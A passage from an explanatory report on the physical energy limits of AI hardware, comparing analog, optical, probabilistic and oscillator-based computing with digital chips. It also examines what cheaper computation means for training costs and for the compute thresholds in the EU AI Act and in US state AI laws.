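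A resistor with a conductance of 10 microsiemens, held at 0.1 V for 10 nanoseconds, releases GV²t = 1 fJ of heat. That covers a multiplication and an addition, so each operation takes 0.5 fJ, about 1/200 of what Rubin uses at 8 bits. The chip also uses no energy to fetch weights from memory, because they stay in the grid as conductances.

### Why precision is expensive

Suppose a circuit drives a wire of capacitance C with a sine wave that swings through a range V. In every cycle it draws a charge of CV from a supply of at least V, which takes an energy of at least CV². The wave's mean square around its average is V²/8, and the mean square of the thermal noise on the wire is kT/C. The signal-to-noise ratio S is therefore

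$$S = \frac{V^2/8}{kT/C} = \frac{CV^2}{8kT}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E_{\min} = CV^2 = 8kT\,S.$$

A larger capacitance reduces the noise and a larger voltage strengthens the signal, but both cost the same energy for the same improvement.

Comparing the noise with the rounding error of a digital number converts S to bits. N bits divide the range V into 2^N steps, and rounding to the nearest step causes a mean square error of one twelfth of the square of the step size. A sine wave spanning V with that much noise has S = 1.5 × 4^N, which is 384 for 4 bits and about 98,000 for 8 bits. Each extra bit multiplies the minimum energy by four.

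The energy of digital multiplication grows much more slowly, roughly with the square of the number of bits. The table compares the analog minimum with Rubin and with Ho and colleagues' limit for CMOS, converted using that square rule.

| Precision | Analog minimum per signal cycle (fJ) | CMOS limit per operation (fJ) | Rubin per operation (fJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0.013 | 0.21 | 51 |
| 8 bits | 3.3 | 0.85 | 103 |
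| 16 bits | 210,000 | 3.4 | 450 |

At one signal per operation, analog's minimum energy is below the CMOS limit up to about 7 bits of precision, and below Rubin's figure up to about 11 bits. Sarpeshkar also found that, in general, analog circuits are more efficient at low precision and digital ones at high precision. He argued that the best design is a mix of the two, which spreads each number over several wires of moderate precision and from time to time restores the signals, as digital gates do.

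### Sharing one readout among many products

The minimum applies to each signal a circuit reads out, and a column of n resistors adds n products into one signal. If only the sum has to be precise, the energy per product falls to 8kT S/n. For 1,000 inputs and an 8-bit sum, that is 3.3 aJ, compared with 1.7 fJ for a multiplication and an addition at the CMOS limit.

Much of this saving disappears if the products have mixed signs. The circuit's range must be wide enough for all n products to have the same sign, but products with random signs mostly cancel, so their sum is typically only √n times as large as one product. With 1,000 inputs, a typical sum fills about 1/32 of the range and loses 5 of its 8 bits. Restoring those bits takes 1,000 times the energy, which cancels the benefit of sharing. Sharing a readout therefore helps most when the products mostly share a sign, or when the neural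 network can tolerate noise in the sums.

### Converters and data movement

Memory, control and most of the software around a neural network are digital, so an analog grid needs converters at its inputs and outputs. A common rule of thumb is that an analog-to-digital converter uses energy per conversion in proportion to the number of levels it can distinguish. At 10 fJ per level, a reasonable figure for a good converter, an 8-bit conversion takes 2.6 pJ, nearly 800 times the thermal minimum.

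Spread over a column of 256 products, or 512 operations, this is 5 fJ per operation, a twentieth of Rubin's energy at 8 bits. But such a column doesn't do true 8-bit arithmetic. An analog memory cell can reliably hold only a few bits, so designers may split an 8-bit weight between two cells and feed in an 8-bit input one bit at a time. This produces 16 partial sums, and converting them all takes 80 fJ per operation, close to Rubin's 103 fJ.

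Even the converted sums aren't exact. A sum of 256 products of 4-bit numbers can need 16 bits, and an 8-bit converter discards the lower 8. Neural networks can often tolerate this if their developers train them with the same errors, but ordinary software can't.

The grid also doesn't remove all data movement, because the results of one layer have to travel to the next. At Dally's figure of 100 fJ per bit per millimetre, moving an 8-bit number 5 mm takes 4 pJ. If the number then feeds 256 columns, the move adds 8 fJ per operation.

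Digital circuits still have to do the steps that a grid handles badly. If matrix multiplication takes 90% of a system's energy, eliminating that energy use would reduce the total by only a factor of ten. Attention is particularly difficult because it multiplies matrices that change with every token, so the chip would have to keep rewriting its analog memory.

### What analog memory chips have achieved

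In *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (2023), Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM describe a chip with 35 million phase-change memory cells, which store weights in the conductance of small pieces of glassy material. They report up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule. They ran a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights on five of these chips, with accuracy close to the software version's.

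That was more than four times the H100's 8-bit efficiency. Three years later, Rubin is about four fifths as efficient as IBM's chip at 8 bits and 1.5 times as efficient at 4 bits, so digital chips have caught up. Capacity is another obstacle. Five chips held 45 million weights, and at that rate a model with 65 billion parameters would need about 7,000 chips. A system with fewer chips would have to load new weights during the computation, losing the main advantage of analog memory.

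EnCharge AI, whose chips compute with charge on capacitors instead of current through resistors, announced a laptop accelerator in 2025. It is specified to perform over 200 trillion operations a second at 8.25 watts, or about 24 trillion per joule. This is 2.5 times Rubin's 8-bit efficiency but only slightly above its 4-bit efficiency. The figures for both chips are manufacturers' peak figures.

High precision is possible with imprecise parts. Zuo and colleagues at Peking University (2025), in *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*, solved equations Ax = b with 24-bit precision using memory cells that store 3 bits each. An analog circuit first produces a rough solution. The machine then calculates the remaining error more precisely and uses the rough circuit again to correct it:

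$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \tilde{A}^{-1}(b - Ax_k),$$

where Ã⁻¹ is the imprecise inverse. Each round adds a few correct bits. The machine does not avoid the price of precision, because it has to calculate the error b − Ax_k from many low-precision slices, much as digital hardware would. Zuo and colleagues measured the accuracy on matrices of 16 by 16 numbers. Their hundredfold energy saving over digital processors comes from a benchmark calculation, not from a complete machine.

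Another weakness of analog memory is that its errors can build up during image generation. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many passes through the same network. Fresh noise partly averages out between passes, but an incorrect conductance pushes every pass in the same direction. *ASSERT* (2026) addresses these persistent errors by adjusting how much randomness the sampling procedure adds at each stage.

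*ASSERT* also cites AIG-CIM, which combines several kinds of in-memory circuit and is more than 100 times as energy-efficient as NVIDIA's RTX 3090, a gaming GPU from 2020. The efficiency of data-centre GPUs rose about 24-fold between the A100, also released in 2020, and Rubin at 4 bits, so much of that lead may already be gone.

### Multiplying with light

If a beam of brightness x passes through a filter that transmits a fraction w of it, the brightness that emerges is wx. A lens can focus many such beams onto one detector, which adds their brightnesses. Miller's argument for optical links also applies here, since the light doesn't have to charge a wire along its path.

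Light has its own noise, called shot noise, because photons arrive at random. A beam that delivers N photons on average varies by about √N, so its signal-to-noise ratio is

$$S = \frac{N^2}{(\sqrt N)^2} = N.$$

A signal of 8-bit quality therefore takes about 98,000 photons. At the infrared wavelength common in optical communication, each photon carries 1.3×10⁻¹⁹ J, so the signal needs about 1.3×10⁻¹⁴ J, four times the electrical minimum. Light is not inherently more precise than a voltage, but it has the advantage that one lens can collect very many products on a single detector. With a million products, the 98,000 photons average about a tenth of a photon per product.

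*Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks Based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (Hamerly et al., 2019) calculates the shot-noise limit for a proposed machine that encodes the inputs and weights in light and multiplies them by interference at the detector. In simulations of networks that classify digits and images, the limit was as low as 5×10⁻²⁰ J for a multiplication and an addition. This is less than the 1.5×10⁻¹⁹ J needed to erase the 52 bits that a conventional 8-bit multiplier overwrites. The optical multiplier doesn't violate Landauer's limit, because it never creates those bits.

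Wang and colleagues (2022) tested the principle in *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication*. An OLED display provided the inputs, a light modulator dimmed each pixel according to its weight, and a detector added up the light. The network recognised handwritten digits with 99% accuracy at 3.1 detected photons per multiplication, and about 90% at 0.66 photons (2.5×10⁻¹⁹ J). Each image has 784 pixels, so at 0.66 photons per multiplication, a sum over the image contains about 520 photons and has a random error of about 4%.

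These energies include only the light that reached the detector. The display, the modulator and the electronics used far more, and a digital computer applied the steps between the layers. The detector's thermal noise also matters at such low light levels. With a capacitance of 10 fF, it is about 40 electrons, more than the 23 electrons of shot noise in a 520-photon signal. To reach the shot-noise limit, a simple detector would need a capacitance nearer Miller's 0.3 fF, which reduces the thermal noise to 7 electrons.

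Two optical processors announced in 2025 give a better idea of total energy. In *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration*, Ahmed and colleagues at Lightmatter used one of them to run standard image-recognition and language models and a program that plays Atari games. The processor does 65.5 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit format in which groups of numbers share a scale.

| Lightmatter's processor | Power (W) | Energy per operation (pJ) |
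|---|---|---|
| Light | 1.6 | 0.024 |
| Electricity | 78 | 1.2 |

Light accounts for only 2% of the power, so even perfectly efficient optics would hardly change the processor's overall efficiency. The whole processor does about 0.8 trillion operations per joule, similar to the A100 and well below the H100's 1.4 trillion.

*Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin et al., 2025) describes a Microsoft machine designed to avoid most conversions between analog and digital signals. Small LEDs emit the light, a modulator applies the weights, and analog electronics process the detected sums and send them back to the LEDs. The signal circulates until it stops changing, and the machine needs to digitise only the final state. It handles 256 weights at a time, and the team used it to classify simple images, reconstruct medical scans and settle financial transactions.

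Kalinin and colleagues project that a larger version could do 500 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, or 2 fJ per operation, which would make it about 50 times as efficient as Rubin. An ordinary chip could in principle match that, since Ho and colleagues estimate that CMOS could use as little as 0.85 fJ per operation at 8 bits.

### Extropic's random bits

Some AI models need random numbers, which digital chips have to generate with arithmetic. Noise-based machines, also called thermodynamic or probabilistic computers, get randomness from the thermal motion that other circuits suppress.

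Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, describe a design by Extropic. It is a grid of cells, each holding a random bit x_i that is either +1 or −1. A cell repeatedly draws a new value, with odds that depend on its neighbours:

$$P(x_i = +1) = \sigma\Big(2\beta\big(\textstyle\sum_j J_{ij}x_j + h_i\big)\Big).$$

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, β sets how strongly the neighbours count, and J and h are the trained parameters. A network of resistors adds up the neighbours' influence as a voltage, and a noisy transistor circuit turns that voltage into a random bit with the right odds. After enough updates, the cells settle into patterns that training has made likely. AI researchers call this kind of model a Boltzmann machine.

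Earlier designs used one such model to represent a whole set of images. Different kinds of image then correspond to deep valleys in an energy landscape, and the cells take an extremely long time to cross from one to another. Jelinčič and colleagues instead chain up to eight models, each removing a little noise from an image, so no single model needs deep valleys.

They built and measured only the random-bit circuit. A simulation on GPUs provided the images, and a physical model provided the energy:

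$$E = T\,K\,L^2\,E_{\text{cell}} = 8 \times 250 \times 70^2 \times 2\ \text{fJ} \approx 20\ \text{nJ per image},$$

for T = 8 models, K = 250 rounds of updates and a grid of L = 70 cells on each side. The task was to generate small black-and-white pictures of clothing from a collection called Fashion-MNIST. Jelinčič and colleagues estimate that the design would match the image quality of a conventional network on a GPU with about 1/10,000 of the energy.

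Much of the 10,000-fold advantage of Extropic's design comes from the baseline, an A100 doing 32-bit arithmetic at about 5×10¹⁰ FLOP/J. Rubin's 4-bit units are about 400 times as efficient. If the conventional network could run on them at full speed, the advantage would shrink to about 25-fold. It might not be able to, since small networks rarely use a GPU fully and may lose quality at 4 bits. The energy model for Extropic's design is also optimistic, because it leaves out supporting circuits and uses idealised resistors, and it could be wrong by up to an order of magnitude.

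The circuit also operates far above the thermal limit. Producing one random bit takes about 350 aJ, or 85,000 kT, and a complete cell update takes nearly 500,000 kT. The energy saving comes mainly from the simple analog circuit and short wires, not from signals as weak as the noise.

More complex images need help from a digital processor, so for small colour photographs Jelinčič and colleagues added a neural network that translates between images and random bits. A conventional generator had to be about ten times as large as this network to match the result. If energy is proportional to network size, the hybrid can't cut energy use by more than about tenfold, however efficient the random-bit grid is. According to The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use*, a report on the journal version, making the models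 larger or more densely connected eventually makes them worse.

The 10,000-fold estimate has nevertheless become a reference point for the field. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) says that simulations suggest savings of 10,000 to 1,000,000 times over GPUs. The paper shows how to build larger programs by fixing some of a machine's random bits and letting the machine sample the others, but again runs every example in software.

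Extropic has since turned to language models. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) introduces models similar to transformers, the networks behind current chatbots, for a planned chip called Z1. It estimates that these models would be over 100 times as energy-efficient on Z1 as on an H100. Each output in the models has only four incoming connections, and conventional programmable chips called FPGAs do the steps that Z1 can't. Extropic (2026) says customers will get early access to Z1 in 2027.

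Transformers compute with numbers, not random bits, so Z1 would have to average many samples to produce each number. The error of an average of n independent bits falls only as 1/√n. Matching the rounding error of a 4-bit number can take 3 × 4⁴ = 768 samples, and matching that of an 8-bit number can take almost 200,000. Each extra bit of precision multiplies the work by four, as it does for analog voltages. The machine can divide the samples among many cells, but it still uses energy for every sample.

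### Measuring a large probabilistic machine

*Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026) provides the most informative energy measurement for a machine of this kind. A p-bit is a circuit that fluctuates between 0 and 1 with adjustable odds, like one of Extropic's cells. UC Santa Barbara, where the project is based, says limited chip capacity and memory bandwidth kept earlier machines to a single chip. The new machine links 18 chips and stores the connection strengths on the chips themselves.

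The task was annealing, in which a network of bits gradually settles into a state of low energy. Many scheduling and routing problems can take this form. The researchers measured how long the machine and a GPU took to come equally close to the best solution:

| Machine | Speed compared with the GPU | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller machine, overclocked | 73 times | more than 50-fold |
| One million p-bits | 17 to 25 times | 3.6- to 5.1-fold |

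The larger machine is up to 25 times as fast as the GPU and uses about a fifth of the energy, so it must draw about five times as much power. The comparison leaves out fixed overhead at the start and end of each run. Even so, a measured fivefold saving on a task that suits the hardware is a useful check on simulated savings of 10,000-fold.

### Computing with fluctuating voltages

Normal Computing, an American company, uses noise in circuits whose voltages vary continuously. Suppose that the energy of a circuit with voltages x is ½xᵀAx, where A is a matrix set by its components. Thermal noise makes the voltages fluctuate, and in equilibrium their covariance, which measures how they vary together, is

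$$\langle x x^{\mathsf T}\rangle = kT\,A^{-1}.$$

Recording the fluctuations therefore gives the inverse of the matrix, which a digital computer would have to calculate. The method again needs many samples, because measuring a variance to within 1% takes about 20,000 independent readings.

*Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (2023) reports the company's first test of this idea. A circuit board with eight coupled electrical oscillators drew random samples from bell-shaped distributions and inverted small matrices. The test was a proof of principle and didn't show an advantage over digital computers.

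Normal Computing's chip, CN101, is meant for larger problems. The company says the chip solves systems of linear equations and draws random samples by a method based on random walks. ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, supports the project. ARIA's *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) reports that the chip produced its first data in August 2025. ARIA describes a 1,000-fold gain in energy efficiency as the target of the company's roadmap but gives no measured comparison with a GPU. It also says it is unclear how far the approach can scale and at what point noise starts to degrade the computation.

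Whitelam (2025), in *Generative thermodynamic computing*, proposes a machine that generates images without any digital network to guide it. Each unit has a value x_i that follows

$$\dot x_i = -\mu\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial x_i} + \sqrt{2\mu kT}\,\eta_i(t).$$

The first term pulls the unit towards lower energy V at a rate set by μ, and the second is thermal noise. To train the machine, Whitelam starts with an image and lets noise gradually destroy it. Training adjusts the connections between units to make the reverse of each step as likely as possible. The trained machine then tends to turn noise into images. The same adjustment also minimises the heat the machine releases as it generates them.

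So far the machine exists only as a digital simulation. It has 784 units that display the image and 512 hidden ones, with over 500,000 adjustable connections. Whitelam trained it on three handwritten digits, and it produced varied versions of them, some garbled. Whitelam did not compare it with a GPU. The minimum heat covers only the motion of the units, and a real machine would also need energy to set and maintain the connections and read the result.

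Such machines could use much weaker signals than ordinary chips. *Nonlinear thermodynamic computing out of equilibrium* (2024) simulated a similar computer that classifies images. It worked reliably once its energies exceeded about 10 kT, compared with more than 1,000 kT in conventional computing. Noise changed the values of all its outputs, but the classification depends only on which output is largest.

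### An image generator made of oscillators

In July 2026, Shepherd (2026), in *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient*, reported on an image generator from the company Unconventional AI. Unconventional AI's *Introducing Un-0* (2026) compares its parts to metronomes on a shared table, which influence each other through the surface until they tick together or in opposition. Each oscillator has a phase θ_i, its position in the cycle, which changes according to

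$$\dot\theta_i = \omega_i + \sum_j K_{ij}\sin(\theta_j - \theta_i).$$

Training sets each oscillator's natural frequency ω_i and the coupling strengths K_ij between oscillators. The phases evolve for a fixed time, and the system then converts them into an image.

Un-0 generates 64-by-64-pixel images across the many categories of ImageNet, a far harder task than generating clothing or digits. It scores 6.74 on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). Unconventional AI says this matches the leading conventional methods when they were first published.

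The oscillators, however, are simulated on conventional hardware. The 1,000-fold saving in the headline is Unconventional AI's goal, not a measurement. A simulation can validate only the image quality, although the company says the model "validates" that physical hardware can run AI workloads more efficiently. In a chip where every oscillator influences every other, the number of connections grows with the square of the number of oscillators, and many of the wires would be long. Charging them could take much of the energy that the oscillators save.

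### Which limits still apply

Each kind of machine described above drops at least one assumption behind the CMOS limits, but other limits remain.

| Machine | Assumption it drops | Limits that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Resistor grid | Separate memory; many switches per operation | Thermal noise in each readout; converters |
| Optical processor | A wire to charge for every signal | Shot noise; modulators and detectors |
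| Random-bit grid | Signals far above the noise | Samples needed for precision; wires between cells |
| Coupled oscillators | Arithmetic in separate digital steps | Noise in the phases; wires and readout |

The Landauer limit applies to all of these approaches, but it hardly matters here because the minimum energy needed to overwrite an 8-bit result is 2.3×10⁻²⁰ J, about one hundred-millionth of the energy used by the 8-bit converter described above.

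Long chains of noisy steps could be a more serious problem, because analog errors accumulate where digital gates would remove them. AlMasri (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Cost of Computing with Heat*, analyses this for artificial neurons that represent bits as temperatures. Random fluctuations in a small heat reservoir give each neuron a minimum error rate ε_min, which no amount of extra energy can reduce. If the whole network may fail with probability ε_net, its depth can't exceed

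$$L_{\max} = \frac{\epsilon_{\text{net}}}{\epsilon_{\min}},$$

and the heat released grows without bound as the depth approaches this value. AlMasri concludes that wide, shallow networks suit such hardware best.

The limit on depth loosens quickly as the reservoir grows, because the minimum error falls roughly exponentially with the reservoir's size. By AlMasri's formula, with temperatures that differ by about 20% and a reservoir with a heat capacity of 1,000k, a network allowed to fail 1% of the time can have about 12 layers. Doubling the reservoir raises that to over 2,000. In systems that compute with voltages or light, designers can likewise reduce the noise by using larger signals, or restore the signals digitally between layers, but this takes more energy or more converters.

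The demonstrations also mostly involve running trained models, while the largest single computations are training runs. Training changes the weights by very small amounts, and an adjustment of one part in 10,000 takes about 14 bits to record. An analog signal with that precision needs at least 13 pJ per cycle, about 30 times the energy of an FP16 operation on Rubin. A hybrid machine could multiply in analog and keep the precise weights in digital memory, but it would have to rewrite its analog weights after every update. The CMOS estimates therefore remain the better guide for large training runs, at least until one of these machines trains a large model with measurably less energy.

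## What an energy limit does to the price of computation

The claim that computation will stay expensive can mean that a computation of a fixed size, such as 10²⁶ operations, will always cost a lot. It can also mean that the largest computations of the day will cost a lot, or that the world's total supply of computation will fall short of what people want. An energy limit does little to keep a fixed computation expensive, because chips can still become much more efficient before they reach the limit. The cost of the largest runs depends mainly on how much developers are willing to spend. Physics limits the total supply, but at a level far above present use.

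### Electricity for a run of fixed size

If electricity costs p dollars per joule, a run of N operations on chips with efficiency η has an electricity bill of

$$\text{cost} = \frac{pN}{\eta}.$$

At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules. Each cell in the table gives the energy, electricity cost and average power of a 100-day run.

| Efficiency (FLOP/J) | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁸ operations | 10³⁰ operations |
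|---|---|---|---|
| H100: 1.4×10¹² | 20 GWh, $2.0 million, 8.2 MW | 2.0 TWh, $200 million, 820 MW | 200 TWh, $20 billion, 82 GW |
| Rubin, 8-bit: 9.7×10¹² | 2.9 GWh, $290,000, 1.2 MW | 290 GWh, $29 million, 120 MW | 29 TWh, $2.9 billion, 12 GW |
| 8 times the H100: 1.1×10¹³ | 2.5 GWh, $250,000, 1.0 MW | 250 GWh, $25 million, 100 MW | 25 TWh, $2.5 billion, 10 GW |
| 207 times the H100: 2.9×10¹⁴ | 95 MWh, $9,500, 40 kW | 9.5 GWh, $950,000, 4.0 MW | 950 GWh, $95 million, 400 MW |
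| Landauer estimate: 3×10¹⁹ | 0.9 kWh, $0.09, 0.4 W | 93 kWh, $9, 39 W | 9.3 MWh, $930, 3.9 kW |

The factor of 8 is Frank and Edwards's estimate for transistors, the factor of 207 is Ho and colleagues' limit for CMOS at 16 bits, and the last row is Forethought's estimate from the Landauer limit.

The table assumes peak speed and counts only the chips, so a real run needs more energy. If the arithmetic units reach 40% of their peak while drawing full power, and the chips account for 40% of the site's electricity, the run needs about six times the energy in the table. The electricity for 10²⁶ operations would then cost $12 million on H100s and about $60,000 at the CMOS limit. NVIDIA's figures for its 100-megawatt Rubin site, however, imply that it could in principle finish 10²⁶ operations at 8 bits in 40 hours and use 4 GWh, only 40% more than the table gives for the chips alone.

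The rows also use different precisions. The H100 row and its two multiples count 16-bit operations, while the Rubin and Landauer rows count 8-bit ones. This is why Rubin nearly matches the row for 8 times the H100's efficiency, although at 16 bits it is only 1.6 times as efficient as the H100. With 4-bit operations, Rubin would need half the energy shown.

These corrections are small compared with the differences between rows. If CMOS gets anywhere near the limit Ho and colleagues estimate, the electricity for a run of 10²⁶ operations will cost less than a car.

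### What this means for thresholds in law

Several laws use a threshold number of operations to decide which AI models they cover. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The threshold is unchanged in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

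American state laws use a threshold ten times as high. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates developers who have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that this threshold is meant to single out the developers of the most resource-intensive models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold and also counts operations used to modify a model later, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois passed a third law in July 2026 that takes effect the same day as New York's. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls the scope of the three laws very similar, except that Illinois will also require independent audits from 2028.

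Many companies can already afford the electricity needed to cross these thresholds, and at the CMOS limit many individuals could too. Crossing the European threshold takes a tenth of the energy in the 10²⁶ column, so the electricity would cost about $200,000 on H100s and $950 at the CMOS limit.

Low precision makes crossing the threshold even cheaper. New York's definition counts "integer or floating-point operations" without setting a precision, so a 4-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. At Ho and colleagues' 4-bit limit, 10²⁶ operations would need $600 of electricity and an average of 2.5 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle. The more cautious estimate, which combines their analysis with Frank and Edwards's, is 5×10¹⁴ FP4 operations per joule. At that efficiency, the same computation would need $5,600 of electricity and an average of 23 kilowatts.

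Cheaper operations bring more developers under these laws without exempting any. JD Supra, a legal news site, cites a projection of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. In Europe, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

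Better algorithms cause the opposite problem by letting developers build equally capable models below the threshold. Raising the threshold to keep the list of regulated models short would make this worse. Article 51 tells the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", but if the aim is to cover all models above a certain capability and few others, better algorithms call for a lower threshold and more efficient hardware calls for a higher one.

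The American laws depend less on the threshold. New York and California impose some duties only on developers with annual revenues above $500 million, so a small firm that crossed 10²⁶ operations cheaply would face fewer requirements. California must also review its definitions every year. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape the law's effects for years.

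### Why the hardware costs more

Electricity is only part of the price of a computation. Suppose a chip costs P dollars, performs s operations a second and lasts for a time T. If it runs all the time, each operation costs

$$\frac{P}{sT} + \frac{p}{\eta}.$$

The first term is the hardware and the second is the electricity. Ho and colleagues compare the two for an H100 that cost $30,000 in 2023 and runs for five years at 700 watts. The electricity costs about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price.

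A developer needs about 11,700 H100s running at peak speed to perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. The chips cost $350 million to buy. The run uses 5.5% of the chips' five-year life, worth about $19 million, and $2 million of electricity. Servers, networks, buildings, staff and failed attempts add to the cost.

An energy limit says nothing about the first term, so the electricity cost is a floor under the price. At the CMOS efficiency limit, the floor for this run is $9,500, and how far the price stays above it depends on how the chips improve:

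- If each chip became 207 times as fast at the same price and power, 57 chips could do the run. They would cost $1.7 million to buy, but 100 days of their life would be worth only about $93,000.
- If each chip became 207 times as efficient but no faster or cheaper, the run would still take 11,700 chips and $19 million of hardware.

The outcome probably lies between these cases. Lowering the voltage also slows a chip, so part of the gain in efficiency would come with less speed per dollar.

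So far, hardware has become cheaper about as fast as it has become more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that the performance bought with an average dollar of AI chip spending has risen by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. It measures performance as a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so low precision does not inflate the figure. Epoch AI's trend for energy efficiency, 40% a year, falls inside that interval, so the rates are too close to show whether electricity is becoming a larger share of the cost. If efficiency stopped improving while price-performance kept rising at 49% a year, electricity would cost as much as hardware in about six years. After that, cheaper chips would reduce the total cost less and less.

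Part of the price of hardware is the seller's profit margin, which physics doesn't determine. Epoch AI finds that Google's TPU v6e chip delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300, but the TPU's price in this comparison is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's includes NVIDIA's profit margin. Ho and colleagues note that the power costs of specialised chips are becoming comparable to their manufacturing costs before markups. More competition could therefore bring the price of computation much closer to the floor set by electricity costs, without any technical advance.

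Shortages can temporarily keep the price of computation much higher than the long-run trend suggests. Epoch AI's estimates show nearly flat price-performance through the middle of 2024, then a rough doubling once buyers moved to the newer Blackwell generation.

### How cheaper energy and better algorithms weaken the limit

Ho and colleagues conclude that a limit on energy efficiency caps the number of operations a fixed budget can buy, however cheap hardware becomes. With H100s, a dollar now buys about 4.7×10¹⁸ 16-bit operations, counting only chips and their electricity. At the CMOS limit with free hardware, it would buy 10²². The price could therefore fall by a factor of about 2,200 at most.

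The conclusion depends on the price of energy, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. If electricity fell to $0.01 per kilowatt-hour, the floor would fall tenfold, just as it would if chips became ten times as efficient. Energy prices have fallen much more slowly than hardware prices, but the physical limits on chips don't prevent energy prices from falling.

Cheap power that is available only some of the time would help less. Suppose an owner of H100s ran them only when solar power was free, a quarter of the time. For 10²⁶ operations, the owner would save $2 million on electricity, but the hardware cost would rise from $19 million to $77 million because the chips would be idle for three quarters of their life. The owner would save money overall only if hardware became much cheaper than electricity.

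Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given result, though they do not change the price of each operation. This matters more if the concern is what an AI system can do rather than how much arithmetic went into it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It attributes this to economic forces, more efficient hardware and better algorithms. Dividing out the 49% yearly improvement that Epoch AI found for hardware leaves a factor of 3 to 7 a year for everything else, which includes competition between sellers as well as better algorithms.

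At the recent rate of decline, a factor of 5 to 10 a year, prices fall 207-fold in two to three years, which matches the whole improvement that Ho and colleagues think CMOS has left. These prices are for running models, however, and training may improve at a different rate. But there is no obvious reason for algorithms to stop improving when chips reach their limit.

Energy is therefore unlikely to keep a fixed computation expensive, and even less likely to keep a fixed capability expensive. Hardware prices, which depend on manufacturing and competition, could keep either expensive for longer.

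### Why the largest runs can stay expensive

So far, as operations have become cheaper, developers have done more of them rather than save money. Epoch AI's data show that spending on AI chips rose from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, although a dollar bought 2.5 times as much performance by the end. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when efficiency raises total use.

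A developer with a fixed power supply can run a larger computation for the same electricity bill each time chips become more efficient. Drawing one gigawatt for 100 days costs $240 million at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. That energy is enough for at most 1.2×10²⁸ operations on H100s, 8×10²⁸ on Rubin at 8 bits, and 2.5×10³⁰ at the CMOS limit.

Efficiency gains currently allow computing power to grow faster than the electrical power it requires. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If efficiency rises by 40% a year, the electrical power those chips need grows about 1.8-fold a year, or 18-fold in five years. Without any gain in efficiency, it would grow almost 100-fold over the same period. An efficiency limit would therefore make it more expensive to stay at the frontier, or slow the frontier down.

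This still does not guarantee that the largest runs stay expensive. Developers might stop making their largest runs larger if doing so no longer produced much better models, or if they found better uses for their chips. Chips would keep improving until they reached their limit, so the cost of matching those runs would fall, as it would for any fixed computation.

Regulators could keep covering only expensive runs by raising the threshold as the largest runs grow. But this could exempt dangerous models, because a model's danger may depend on what it can do rather than on how it compares with the newest models. If 10²⁶ operations are enough to train a dangerous model today, they will still be enough when the largest runs use 10³⁰, and many more people will be able to afford them.

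### How much computation the world could supply

Total computation equals the power available multiplied by efficiency. Forethought's rough note estimates how far the power could grow, along with how much better AI software could become:

| Source of growth | Room to grow | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of electricity | 100-fold | From 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity to 10–30% |
| Solar power on Earth | 3,000-fold | Increase over the energy that the economy captures now |
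| Solar power in space | a further billionfold | Capture of all the energy the sun emits |
| Software | about 10¹²-fold | Training becomes far more efficient than human learning |

The first two rows multiply to 300,000, which Forethought rounds to five orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues' estimate leaves roughly two more for CMOS, so total computation on Earth could grow by about seven orders of magnitude before any improvement in software. If the power used by AI chips grew 1.8-fold a year, it would take about 22 years to grow 300,000-fold, so power plants, grid connections and chip factories are much closer constraints on AI than the supply of energy in nature.

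The solar figure is best read as an upper bound. The world economy uses roughly 20 terawatts, so 3,000 times as much would be 6×10¹⁶ watts, about a third of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Panels that turn a quarter of the light into electricity couldn't produce that much even if they caught all of it, and coming close would leave little sunlight for farms and forests. With a supply 100 times smaller, AI could still grow more than a thousandfold.

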